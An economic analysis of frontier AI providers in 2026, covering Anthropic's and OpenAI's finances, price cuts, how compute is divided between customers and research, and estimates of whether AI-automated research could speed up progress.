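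The 16 million answers would have cost $800,000 if each was 2,000 tokens long and was billed at Opus 5's output price of $25 per million tokens. The developer still has to train a strong model of its own to learn from them, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability they passed on. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming copying for its rivals' progress. Still, a provider that spends billions on research has a serious problem if a rival can buy useful training data from it for less than a million dollars.

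Stratechery believes the copying is real and that nearly everyone except the frontier labs benefits from ignoring it, because open-weight models come without the labs' markup. It adds that better free models also raise the labs' compute costs, because they make chips more useful to other companies, which then bid up the price.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Operating profit is the amount left after also subtracting research, training, salaries and marketing. In our running example, a job that sells for $10 and costs $2 to serve has a gross margin of 80%. If the company spends another $9 per job on research, it makes an operating loss of $1 per job.

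Anthropic's prospectus and its November 2 amendment contain the best public financial accounts of a frontier provider. The table uses figures from Sacra and from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first quarter's compute and operating result were calculated by subtraction from nine-month totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue left after compute | Operating result |
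|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 28% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% | −$0.6 billion |

The compute bill covers research and training as well as serving, so these percentages aren't gross margins. If compute were the only cost of serving, the gross margin would be higher. But Anthropic also pays the cloud companies that resell its models. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them.

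This also explains why the margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is so far above the table's. The margin after all compute was at most 52% in any quarter, so the 85% figure must exclude a large part of compute spending. A company can have such a margin and still lose money.

Anthropic's compute spending fell from $1.72 per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to 57 cents a year later. The third quarter of 2026 was worse than the second mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts. The quarter's operating loss also included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

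Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from accounting changes, mostly because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable. This reflects a rising share price, not money spent, as Mowshowitz explains about a similar loss earlier in the year. Over the nine months, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

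OpenAI's published figures are older and much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main numbers from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it lost $20.9 billion from operations and spent about $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic's finances changed so much in a year that OpenAI's 2025 figures are a poor guide to its position in late 2026.

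Anthropic's margins could also fall quickly. By the November amendment, it had committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly $70 billion of it due within 12 months. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) warned that these commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

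### Why prices fell

*What AI slowdown?* (Nolan 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed their September price cuts to efficiency. This is plausible for Opus 5.5, since its main prices fell by only 20% and Anthropic said it needs less compute than Opus 5.

Falling costs can't so easily explain the 80% cut to Luna's price. OpenAI disclosed one improvement that reduced the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20% and another that made generating tokens over 15% more efficient. If both apply fully to Luna, its serving cost fell by about 30%. If the new output price of $1.20 just covers the new cost, the old cost was about $1.72, and 71% of the old $6 price was markup. If the new price is above cost, the old markup was even higher.

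So unless its costs fell by far more than it disclosed, OpenAI either had a large markup on Luna in June or began selling it at a loss in July. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below serving cost and that lenders are covering the difference. A large markup in June seems more likely to us, because many hosts sell small open-weight models at similar prices, and lenders can't be covering losses for all of them. We can't be sure without knowing Luna's size or serving cost.

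Rivalry best explains the timing and depth of the cuts. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that reduced their ability to profit from AI. Both companies also undercut their own best models with cheaper ones within weeks. A monopolist would have kept its cheaper model worse, but OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have expected that doing so would lose them customers to each other.

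The price war had cost Anthropic little by the end of September. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3% to 4% of what it would otherwise have earned on the same usage. But Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the quarter ended, and the price cut to Fable came in November, so most of the effect will appear in later accounts.

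Another possibility is that the companies kept prices low to show fast growth before selling shares. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) observed that both needed to convince investors that their businesses were sustainable. Growth would help convince them, but low margins wouldn't. Some of the cuts began as promotions, including the August offer on Sol and the launch price of Sonnet 5. But Anthropic made Sonnet's price permanent, and OpenAI replaced Sol with a cheaper model before the offer ran out. Anthropic also kept discounting after its shares were on the market. OpenAI's share sale isn't expected until 2027, so this motive may still affect its prices.

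Even so, better models kept a premium. Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, and Fable 5.2 cost twice as much as Opus 5.5. Bertrand's model therefore doesn't describe the upper end of the market. It fits the cheap end better, where prices fell by 75% to 90% within months and free models limited what providers could charge. The premium also depends on staying ahead of competitors. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

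Limited capacity helps explain the rest. Three Cournot sellers facing an elasticity of 1.25 would have a markup of 27% of the price, while Anthropic had 42% of its revenue left after paying for all its compute. But the 42% is an average, which can overstate market power because the Cournot figure is the markup on an extra job. Suppose a provider gets three quarters of its chip-hours on long contracts at $2 and the rest at short notice for $4. Its average cost is $2.50, so at a price of $5 its average margin is 50%. Any extra job has to run on $4 chip-hours, so the markup on that job is only 20% of the price.

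A provider in that position has less reason to cut prices than one with spare chips. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic, according to Stratechery. That autumn, OpenAI had the lower prices. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Anthropic’s Hard Cap vs OpenAI’s Soft Touch* that Anthropic was ending large customers' discounts once they reached the usage limit in their contracts. Anthropic's offers of 30% discounts in November fit this account less well, unless it had found more compute by then or was willing to use expensive chips to win customers for its newer products.

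## How a provider divides its compute between customers and research

When all of a provider's chips are busy, it can serve another customer only by taking chips from its researchers. It can order more over a few years, but not immediately. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, a podcast transcript, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says nobody can buy a gigawatt of compute (roughly 700,000 H100 chips) and have it delivered next week. For now, then, the provider must decide how much of a fixed amount of compute to sell.

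The provider does best when the last chip-hour it sells earns as much as that hour would be worth in research. Suppose a customer pays $6 for an hour that would be worth $9 to the researchers. Moving that hour to research gains $3. Moving more hours gains less each time, and eventually nothing, because the researchers have already run their best experiments and the remaining customers are those who pay the most.

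### Amodei's stylised firm

Amodei described to Patel an imaginary AI company that spends $50 billion a year on compute to serve customers and another $50 billion on compute for training. It earns $150 billion from its customers, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. Amodei called this a toy model and said the numbers weren't Anthropic's. The model leaves out salaries and all other costs besides compute.

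Each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $3. In our running example, a job takes one chip-hour, which costs $2, so the job would sell for $6.

Whether half is the right share depends on what research is worth. Let R be the company's research compute in billions of dollars a year, and suppose the research is worth A × ln(R) billion dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of research compute is then worth the same amount, whether from $10 billion to $20 billion a year or from $40 billion to $80 billion. A 1% increase is always worth about A/100 billion dollars, or $1.5 billion if A is 150.

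The company wants to maximise its revenue plus the value of its research, minus its compute bill:

3 × (100 − R) + A × ln(R) − 100

Another $1 billion of research compute adds A/R billion dollars of research value and costs $3 billion in lost sales. The two are equal when R = A/3.

| A | Compute for research | Compute for customers | Revenue | Revenue minus compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | +$50 billion |
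| 240 | $80 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion | −$40 billion |
| 300 | $100 billion | none | none | −$100 billion |

Amodei's even split is therefore right if A is 150. If A is 240 or 300, a company that chooses the best split still reports a large loss because the research pays off later, so a loss doesn't prove that a provider has misjudged the split.

The amount the company spends on research, R = A/3, doesn't depend on its total compute. If the company had $200 billion of compute and could still sell all it wanted at $3, it would spend the same amount on research and sell the rest. In this model, research keeps pace with a growing supply of compute only if research becomes more valuable or the price customers pay for compute falls.

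### Why research puts a floor under the price

When A is 150, the last chip-hour is worth $6 to the researchers, so the company won't sell it for less, even if a rival has an identical model. Two Bertrand competitors would cut the price of the job to $2 if they had idle chips, but only to $6 if they didn't.

The pricing formulas from earlier sections still apply, with $6 in place of the $2 cost. At an elasticity of 1.25, three Cournot competitors would charge about $8.18, and a monopolist would charge $30. These estimates are a little too high, because a provider that sells less has more compute left for research, which makes its last research hour worth less.

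The floor applies to an hour of compute, not to a token or a finished job. If a new model does the job in half an hour, the floor for that job falls to $3. Valuable research can therefore keep compute expensive while AI work gets cheaper, as it did in 2026.

A company that does no research has no such price floor. If a company that hosts open-weight models rents chips for $2 an hour, it will sell an hour of chip time for anything above $2 plus its small running costs. As long as these hosts have enough chips, work that an open-weight model can do will sell for close to $2 per hour of chip time, and the frontier providers will leave that work to the hosts.

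But hosts and frontier providers rent chips in the same market. A provider that gets $6 of value from a chip-hour can outbid a host that expects to sell it for $2.50, which pushes up the rent. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. A 30% rise would take a $2 rent to $2.60, still far below $6. The two companies used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they didn't yet set the price for the whole market.

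The lowest price a provider would accept also depends on whether its chips can do both research and customer work. Rao says that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia for research, for its own staff and for customers, and can move them between uses at fairly short notice. This flexibility took years to build. A provider whose chips can only serve customers gives up no research by selling their use, so it would accept a lower price.

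### Why some sales survive

When A is 300, the company in the table sells nothing. That result depends on the price staying at $3 however little the company sells. In practice, customers with the least valuable work would drop out first, and the rest would pay more.

Suppose the elasticity of demand is 2, so the price rises by about 41% when sales halve. The table below covers two cases. In the first, several identical companies each have $100 billion of compute, and competition pushes the price down to what the compute is worth in research. In the second, a single company with no rivals charges twice that value, the price given by the markup rule at this elasticity. Prices are per dollar of compute.

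| A | Each competitor sells | Price | A single company sells | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $50 billion | $3.00 | $27 billion | $4.10 |
| 240 | $34 billion | $3.64 | $14 billion | $5.60 |
| 300 | $27 billion | $4.10 | $10 billion | $6.67 |

When A is 300, each competitor still sells about a quarter of its compute. It takes in about $110 billion, enough to pay the whole compute bill.

If a company put all $100 billion into research, the last dollar would be worth A/100, which is $3 when A is 300. So it would keep selling as long as any customer offered more than $3 for what a dollar of compute can do. If some customers would pay $50, the company wouldn't stop selling to them until A reached 5,000. With A that high, 1% more research compute would be worth $50 billion.

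Superintelligent AI would probably increase both the value of research and what customers will pay. If both doubled, the provider would divide its compute the same way as before. Research would crowd out customers only if its value rose proportionally more than what customers will pay. The next section covers whether it would.

### Should research get more than half?

Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50% share as a constant. He argued that if AI progress is fast and more compute makes it faster, a company should spend more than half its compute on research and not make a profit.

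Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. Raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% gives it only 1.4 times as much, which would make the model slightly better. The extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He didn't insist on exactly 50%, but he expected the share to be far from both 5% and 95%. Patel answered that even with diminishing returns, the return on another "genius" could be quite high.

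Moving $20 billion of compute from customers to research loses $60 billion of revenue. By the formula above, it adds A × ln(1.4) in research value, which is about $50 billion if A is 150 and $81 billion if A is 240. The move is worthwhile if A is above about 178. Amodei and Patel can therefore agree that returns diminish and still disagree about the split, because they disagree about how much research is worth to begin with.

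The logarithm is only an illustration. Amodei based his argument on the finding that models' test results improve by roughly equal steps each time the amount of training is multiplied by the same factor, but equal steps in ability may not bring in equal amounts of money. Suppose each doubling of research compute adds one step of ability. If each step adds $100 billion to the model's value, the logarithm is right. If each step doubles the model's value, then doubling the compute doubles the value, and returns don't diminish. If each step more than doubles the value, each extra dollar of research is worth more than the last, and the best plan may be to put everything into research.

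The formula also makes the first few dollars of research enormously valuable, so a provider that follows it always does some. This assumption is reasonable for a frontier provider because, as Amodei told Patel, a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers.

### Paying for next year's compute

Amodei's other reason for selling was that a company without revenue couldn't pay for the next year's compute.

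If the company in the example can't borrow or sell shares, it has to cover its $100 billion compute bill from sales. At $3 of revenue per dollar of compute, it must sell at least $33 billion of compute, however valuable its research is. If A is 300, it will sell exactly that much and use the other $67 billion for research. It behaves as though each dollar of revenue were worth $1.50, because it needs revenue to keep doing research.

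Some providers can raise plenty of money, however. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its October filing and still had $131 billion on hand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. The cash would cover more than three years of compute at that rate without any customers, but less than two years at the rate of Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months. Investors presumably provided so much because they had seen revenue grow, which supports Amodei's argument, but a provider that has already raised the money can go without customers for a while.

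Besides revenue, customers give a provider information it can use to improve its models. Rao says that customers tell Anthropic where its models get stuck, and that Anthropic then targets these problems in training. Some of this information would be hard to get from a provider's own experiments.

The third part of Amodei's argument is that demand is hard to predict, and whatever compute customers don't buy goes to research. Suppose customers of the company in the example want only $30 billion of compute at the $3 price. Revenue is $90 billion, research gets $70 billion of compute and the company loses $10 billion. If they want $70 billion of compute, revenue is $210 billion, research gets $30 billion and the profit is $110 billion. Amodei concluded that a profit in this industry means the provider underestimated demand, and a loss means it overestimated demand.

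In the allocation model, a provider wouldn't let a surge in customer demand cut research compute that far. If A is 150 and research has only $30 billion of compute, the last dollar of research compute is worth $5, so selling it for $3 is a mistake. With an elasticity of 2, the provider should raise its price to about $3.37 and sell about $55 billion of compute.

Rao's account of how Anthropic divides its compute is closer to this model than to Amodei's. In the *Invest Like the Best* podcast episode *Krishna Rao* (2026), he describes daily meetings to allocate compute between developing models, internal use and customers. He says each team explains what it would do with the compute, and they discuss the return on each use. He also says Anthropic "will not go below" a certain amount for model development, even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

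A provider can also pay extra for more chips at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion this way, about half of its compute bill for the third quarter. If Anthropic judged this well, the last hour of chip time it used, whether for customers or research, was worth at least the higher price.

### Why not buy far more compute?

If a dollar of compute is worth $3 whether it goes to customers or research, the company should want much more of it. Patel asked whether Amodei expected a profit only because the company was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei denied this and said the problem was the risk of guessing wrong.

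He gave the example of a company whose revenue has grown tenfold every year and could reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If it ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match, but its revenue came to only $800 billion, it would inevitably go bankrupt. Misjudging the timing of its growth by one year would be enough to cause this.

Patel pointed out that a provider with very capable AI could use spare compute for AI research, which makes overbuying less wasteful. Suppose the company in the example orders $200 billion of compute, but customers still want only $50 billion of it. That leaves $150 billion of compute for research instead of $50 billion. If A is 150, the extra research is worth about $165 billion, more than the $100 billion it cost. But the company has $150 billion of revenue to pay a $200 billion bill, so without another $50 billion in cash or loans, it fails before the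 research pays off.

So Amodei and Patel are both partly right. The more valuable research is, the less a provider wastes by ordering too much compute, but it still has to pay for the compute before it benefits from the research. A provider with a lot of cash, or a rich parent company such as Google, can therefore take a bigger risk on compute than one that relies on its revenue.

### What share goes to research?

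Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic used about half of their compute, or a little more, for research in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference that year, after giving research a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on figures from The Information, which reported $4.1 billion spent on training and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. If compute was the only cost of serving customers, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference, and research made up about 60% of its compute spending.

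Anthropic's customers paid about $1.67 for each dollar of compute that served them, not the $3 behind Amodei's even split, so these shares support his split less than they appear to. If Anthropic divided its compute well, its last dollar of research compute was also worth about $1.67, or possibly less if it couldn't have found more customers at that price.

OpenAI's research spending also grew, from about $5 billion on compute in 2024. Its total cloud bill for 2025 was $16 billion, according to media reports cited by Epoch AI, so if half of that went to research, it spent about $8 billion. In the allocation model, research spending rises only if research becomes more valuable or the price of compute falls. But OpenAI's spending may also have risen because it ordered more compute than its customers turned out to need.

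The research share also depends on what is counted. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rao describes this as "basically inference" with a reward attached, so a chip may be doing nearly the same work for a researcher as for a customer. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on compute that OpenAI's totals probably leave out. Epoch AI thinks including it could add around 25% to OpenAI's compute. All of that is inference, so it would lower the research share from 50% to 40%.

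The share of compute that goes to inference is also larger than the share that serves paying customers. ChatGPT has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing. Stratechery argues that serving this audience has become an opportunity cost for OpenAI, because the same compute could run agents for companies that pay well. OpenAI may still earn money from free users later, through subscriptions or advertising.

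Anthropic's filings give newer figures but don't split compute spending between research and customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, compared with 67 cents at Amodei's imaginary company. The research share depends on how much revenue each dollar of compute spent on serving customers brought in. Research got 14% of the compute if that figure was $2, 43% if it was $3, and 74% if it was about $6.67 (a gross margin of 85%). Determining whether research is crowding out customers at Anthropic would require a separate figure for at least one of the two uses.

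### Companies that put customers second, and one that put them first

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in a call with investors quoted by Stratechery that new AI chips go first to Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and then to research and development. Customers of Azure, its cloud business, get the remainder. Azure's growth fell short of investors' expectations, but Hood said it would have been above 40 percent if Azure had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

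This is a clear case of a company turning down sales because it had a better use for its compute. But that use was mostly Microsoft's own products and only partly research, so the company was in part choosing between two ways of selling AI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said that Microsoft's own products have higher gross margins and that their customers are worth more over time.

Google divides its chips more evenly. It says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Gemini and chips rented to other companies. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind's research and products together use slightly less than half of Google's total. If research were worth far more to Google than the rent on its chips, we would expect it to rent out fewer of them.

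SpaceXAI went furthest in the other direction. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips. SpaceXAI's total compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to only about 600,000 to 700,000 H100s. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. That would be about $5.70 per chip-hour for Colossus 1 alone, so the actual rate is lower because the payment also covers part of the second data centre. Epoch AI thinks the rate may still include a large premium. SpaceXAI is trying to catch up with other labs, but it rented a large part of its compute to a competitor, presumably because the rent was worth more to it than the research it could have done. This suggests that the value of research varies a lot between labs, and that chips can move to the lab that values them most.

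### Researchers who use AI

Providers also use compute to run AI for their own staff. Rao says Anthropic could earn "billions of dollars of revenue" with the compute its employees use. It gives up that revenue because the models help build the next generation.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI gave up that much only if customers would have bought the same computer time at list prices. If it would have had to offer discounts to sell that time, the opportunity cost was lower.

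This use is probably still a small part of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI has 1,000 researchers who each use the median amount, and each $3 of usage at list prices costs it $1 of compute, they would use about $200 million of compute a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents may not stay small for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that it had recently been doubling roughly every month. Six more doublings would raise it from $200 million to nearly $13 billion a year, or about a quarter of OpenAI's 2026 budget. Long before then, OpenAI would have to decide whether additional compute was more valuable for AI research agents, experiments or paying customers.

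## Why returns might concentrate in AI research

Research may gain value faster than sales, mainly because AI can do AI research, so each better model speeds up work on the next.

### The feedback argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the argument to Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), beginning with the history of computer chips. While the computing a dollar could buy rose a million-fold, the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. A million-fold rise is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is about 4, so each doubling of research effort brought four to five doublings of computing per dollar.

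If AI had been doing that research, every doubling of computing power would also have doubled the number of researchers. The industry would have needed about one doubling in every four or five to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The other doublings would have made the next round of research faster.

Shulman expected software improvements to matter more than chip improvements at first, because better software can run immediately on every chip a company owns, while a better chip design helps only the chips made after it. AI could also speed up software progress without completely replacing researchers. If software efficiency doubles every eight months, AI that makes researchers twice as productive could shorten that to four months, and the better AI that results could shorten it again.

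### When progress speeds up

Economists describe this loop with a formula for how fast software improves:

yearly gain in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, which we can think of as the amount of work one chip does, R is research effort and δ is a constant. (A, R and λ had other meanings in earlier sections.) The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate of A by 29% for the same research effort.

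If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ exceeds β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

The table shows what different ratios would mean if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

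| r | The tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 months | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 0.9 months | 2.3 years |

With a ratio just above 1, progress wouldn't look much like an explosion for years. At 1.2, progress is only twice as fast after software efficiency has doubled ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level.

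The formula also can't hold forever, because at 1.2 it makes software infinitely efficient after about seven and a half years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If a new model always takes at least a month to train and test, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

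### Estimates of the ratio

If research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this method to language models. The work a chip can do at a fixed quality rose about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff rose about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

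Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024), and with the range in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
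| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields | none | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. The least reliable input is the growth rate of efficiency. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of it, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Using only one of them would put r anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4, depending on which one was used.

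The lowest of the four comes from a study that retrained old models with and without each new technique. Together, the techniques made training about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but those that help equally at any scale contributed only a 2.6-fold gain. The rest depended on models getting bigger. If a company's compute stopped growing, much of that progress might stop too, which would weaken the feedback argument.

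Tadepalli also questions an assumption behind all these estimates, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research only people can do must shrink fast enough. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and people must do 10% of the work, even free and instant AI can speed up research at most tenfold.

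This second condition looks easier to meet. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates around 60% of the research work that people still have to do. When all the uncertain numbers were varied, the share of human work shrank fast enough in 85% of simulations, efficiency grew fast enough in 56%, and both happened in 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because it reflects the spread of published estimates and the simulations leave out the compute that experiments need.

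### Do researchers need more experiments?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If thinking becomes almost free while the number of chips stays the same, experiments may limit how fast research advances.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible raises its compute per researcher by σ%. With K for research compute, L for research labour and γ for the weight on compute, the standard formula is

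research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, more thinking can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. If compute and labour start out equally important, unlimited thinking raises research effort at most 2-fold when σ is 0.5, 5-fold when it is 0.7 and 512-fold when it is 0.9. A 512-fold increase would allow an enormous acceleration, so how far σ is below 1 matters more in practice than whether it is below 1.

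*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. It fits two versions of the model to 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

The first version counts raw compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, the labs bought so much more of it that the estimated σ is 2.58. At that value, thinking and compute are good substitutes, and progress can accelerate if r is above 1.

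The second version counts how many experiments a lab could run at the size of its best models. Those models kept growing, so each full-size experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. In this version, thinking can't replace experiments at all, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

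Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they report that their checks left both conclusions unchanged.

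A lab can also run a thousand times as many tests if its researchers can predict how a full-size model will behave from tests a thousandth of its size. Whitfill and Wu hold this ability to predict constant, but superintelligent AI would probably be better at it than people are.

Whitfill later wrote a paper on these feedback effects with eight other economists. In a note about it, METR (2026) lists data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as possible bottlenecks. METR finds the evidence for each less than overwhelming and concludes that it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

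The shortage of experiments that prevents an explosion also makes research chips more valuable, which gives a provider a reason to sell less. If σ is 0.7, unlimited free thinking raises research effort only 5-fold, but it makes an extra chip-hour of experiments ten times as productive.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

AI agents were doing a fair amount of research work by late 2026, but under human direction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves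 models to customers.

These figures come from real work instead of a fixed test, so the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned which tasks to hand over. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

Greater use of coding agents didn't bring a similar rise in experiments. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the charts in OpenAI's November report. Researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per person about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. We would expect this if chips limited the number of experiments. But counting experiments doesn't measure their quality, and agents may have helped researchers choose better ones.

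Suppose a lab learned twice as much per chip-hour when agents chose its experiments as when its researchers did. The lab could then learn the same amount with half the compute, so better thinking would replace some experiments.

Inventing a new method seems much harder for AI than the tasks OpenAI measured. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could match a recent human discovery they had never seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye present this as an early result, and it covers only one invention.

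*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the broadest measurement, METR's investigation of Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

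But *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post (dprkay, 2026), points out that another explanation fits the public data about as well. Anthropic's progress may have jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and then continued at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump from a bigger model comes mostly from more compute, not from AI improving itself.

Even a true doubling of speed wouldn't prove that r is above 1, because the formula's threshold assumes that compute has stopped growing. The labs were giving their agents far more compute every month, so better software wasn't the only reason research effort was growing.

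### Research or ordinary work?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI would be worth more doing all other jobs than doing research. They accept that even AI that could only do research would be very valuable.

Their first argument is historical. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private-sector research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research contributed about the same amount, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

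They also compare the effects of increasing labour and research. Raising all labour by 1% raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect they expect from a 1% increase in research. They calculate that research would have only half the effect of labour even if it caused all the productivity growth that equipment doesn't explain. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so it has far more wages for AI to replace.

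Their second argument is that a researcher's job is hard to automate. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight involve handling samples, using instruments or managing people. They expect AI to have taken over many jobs that are more routine by the time it can do all of that.

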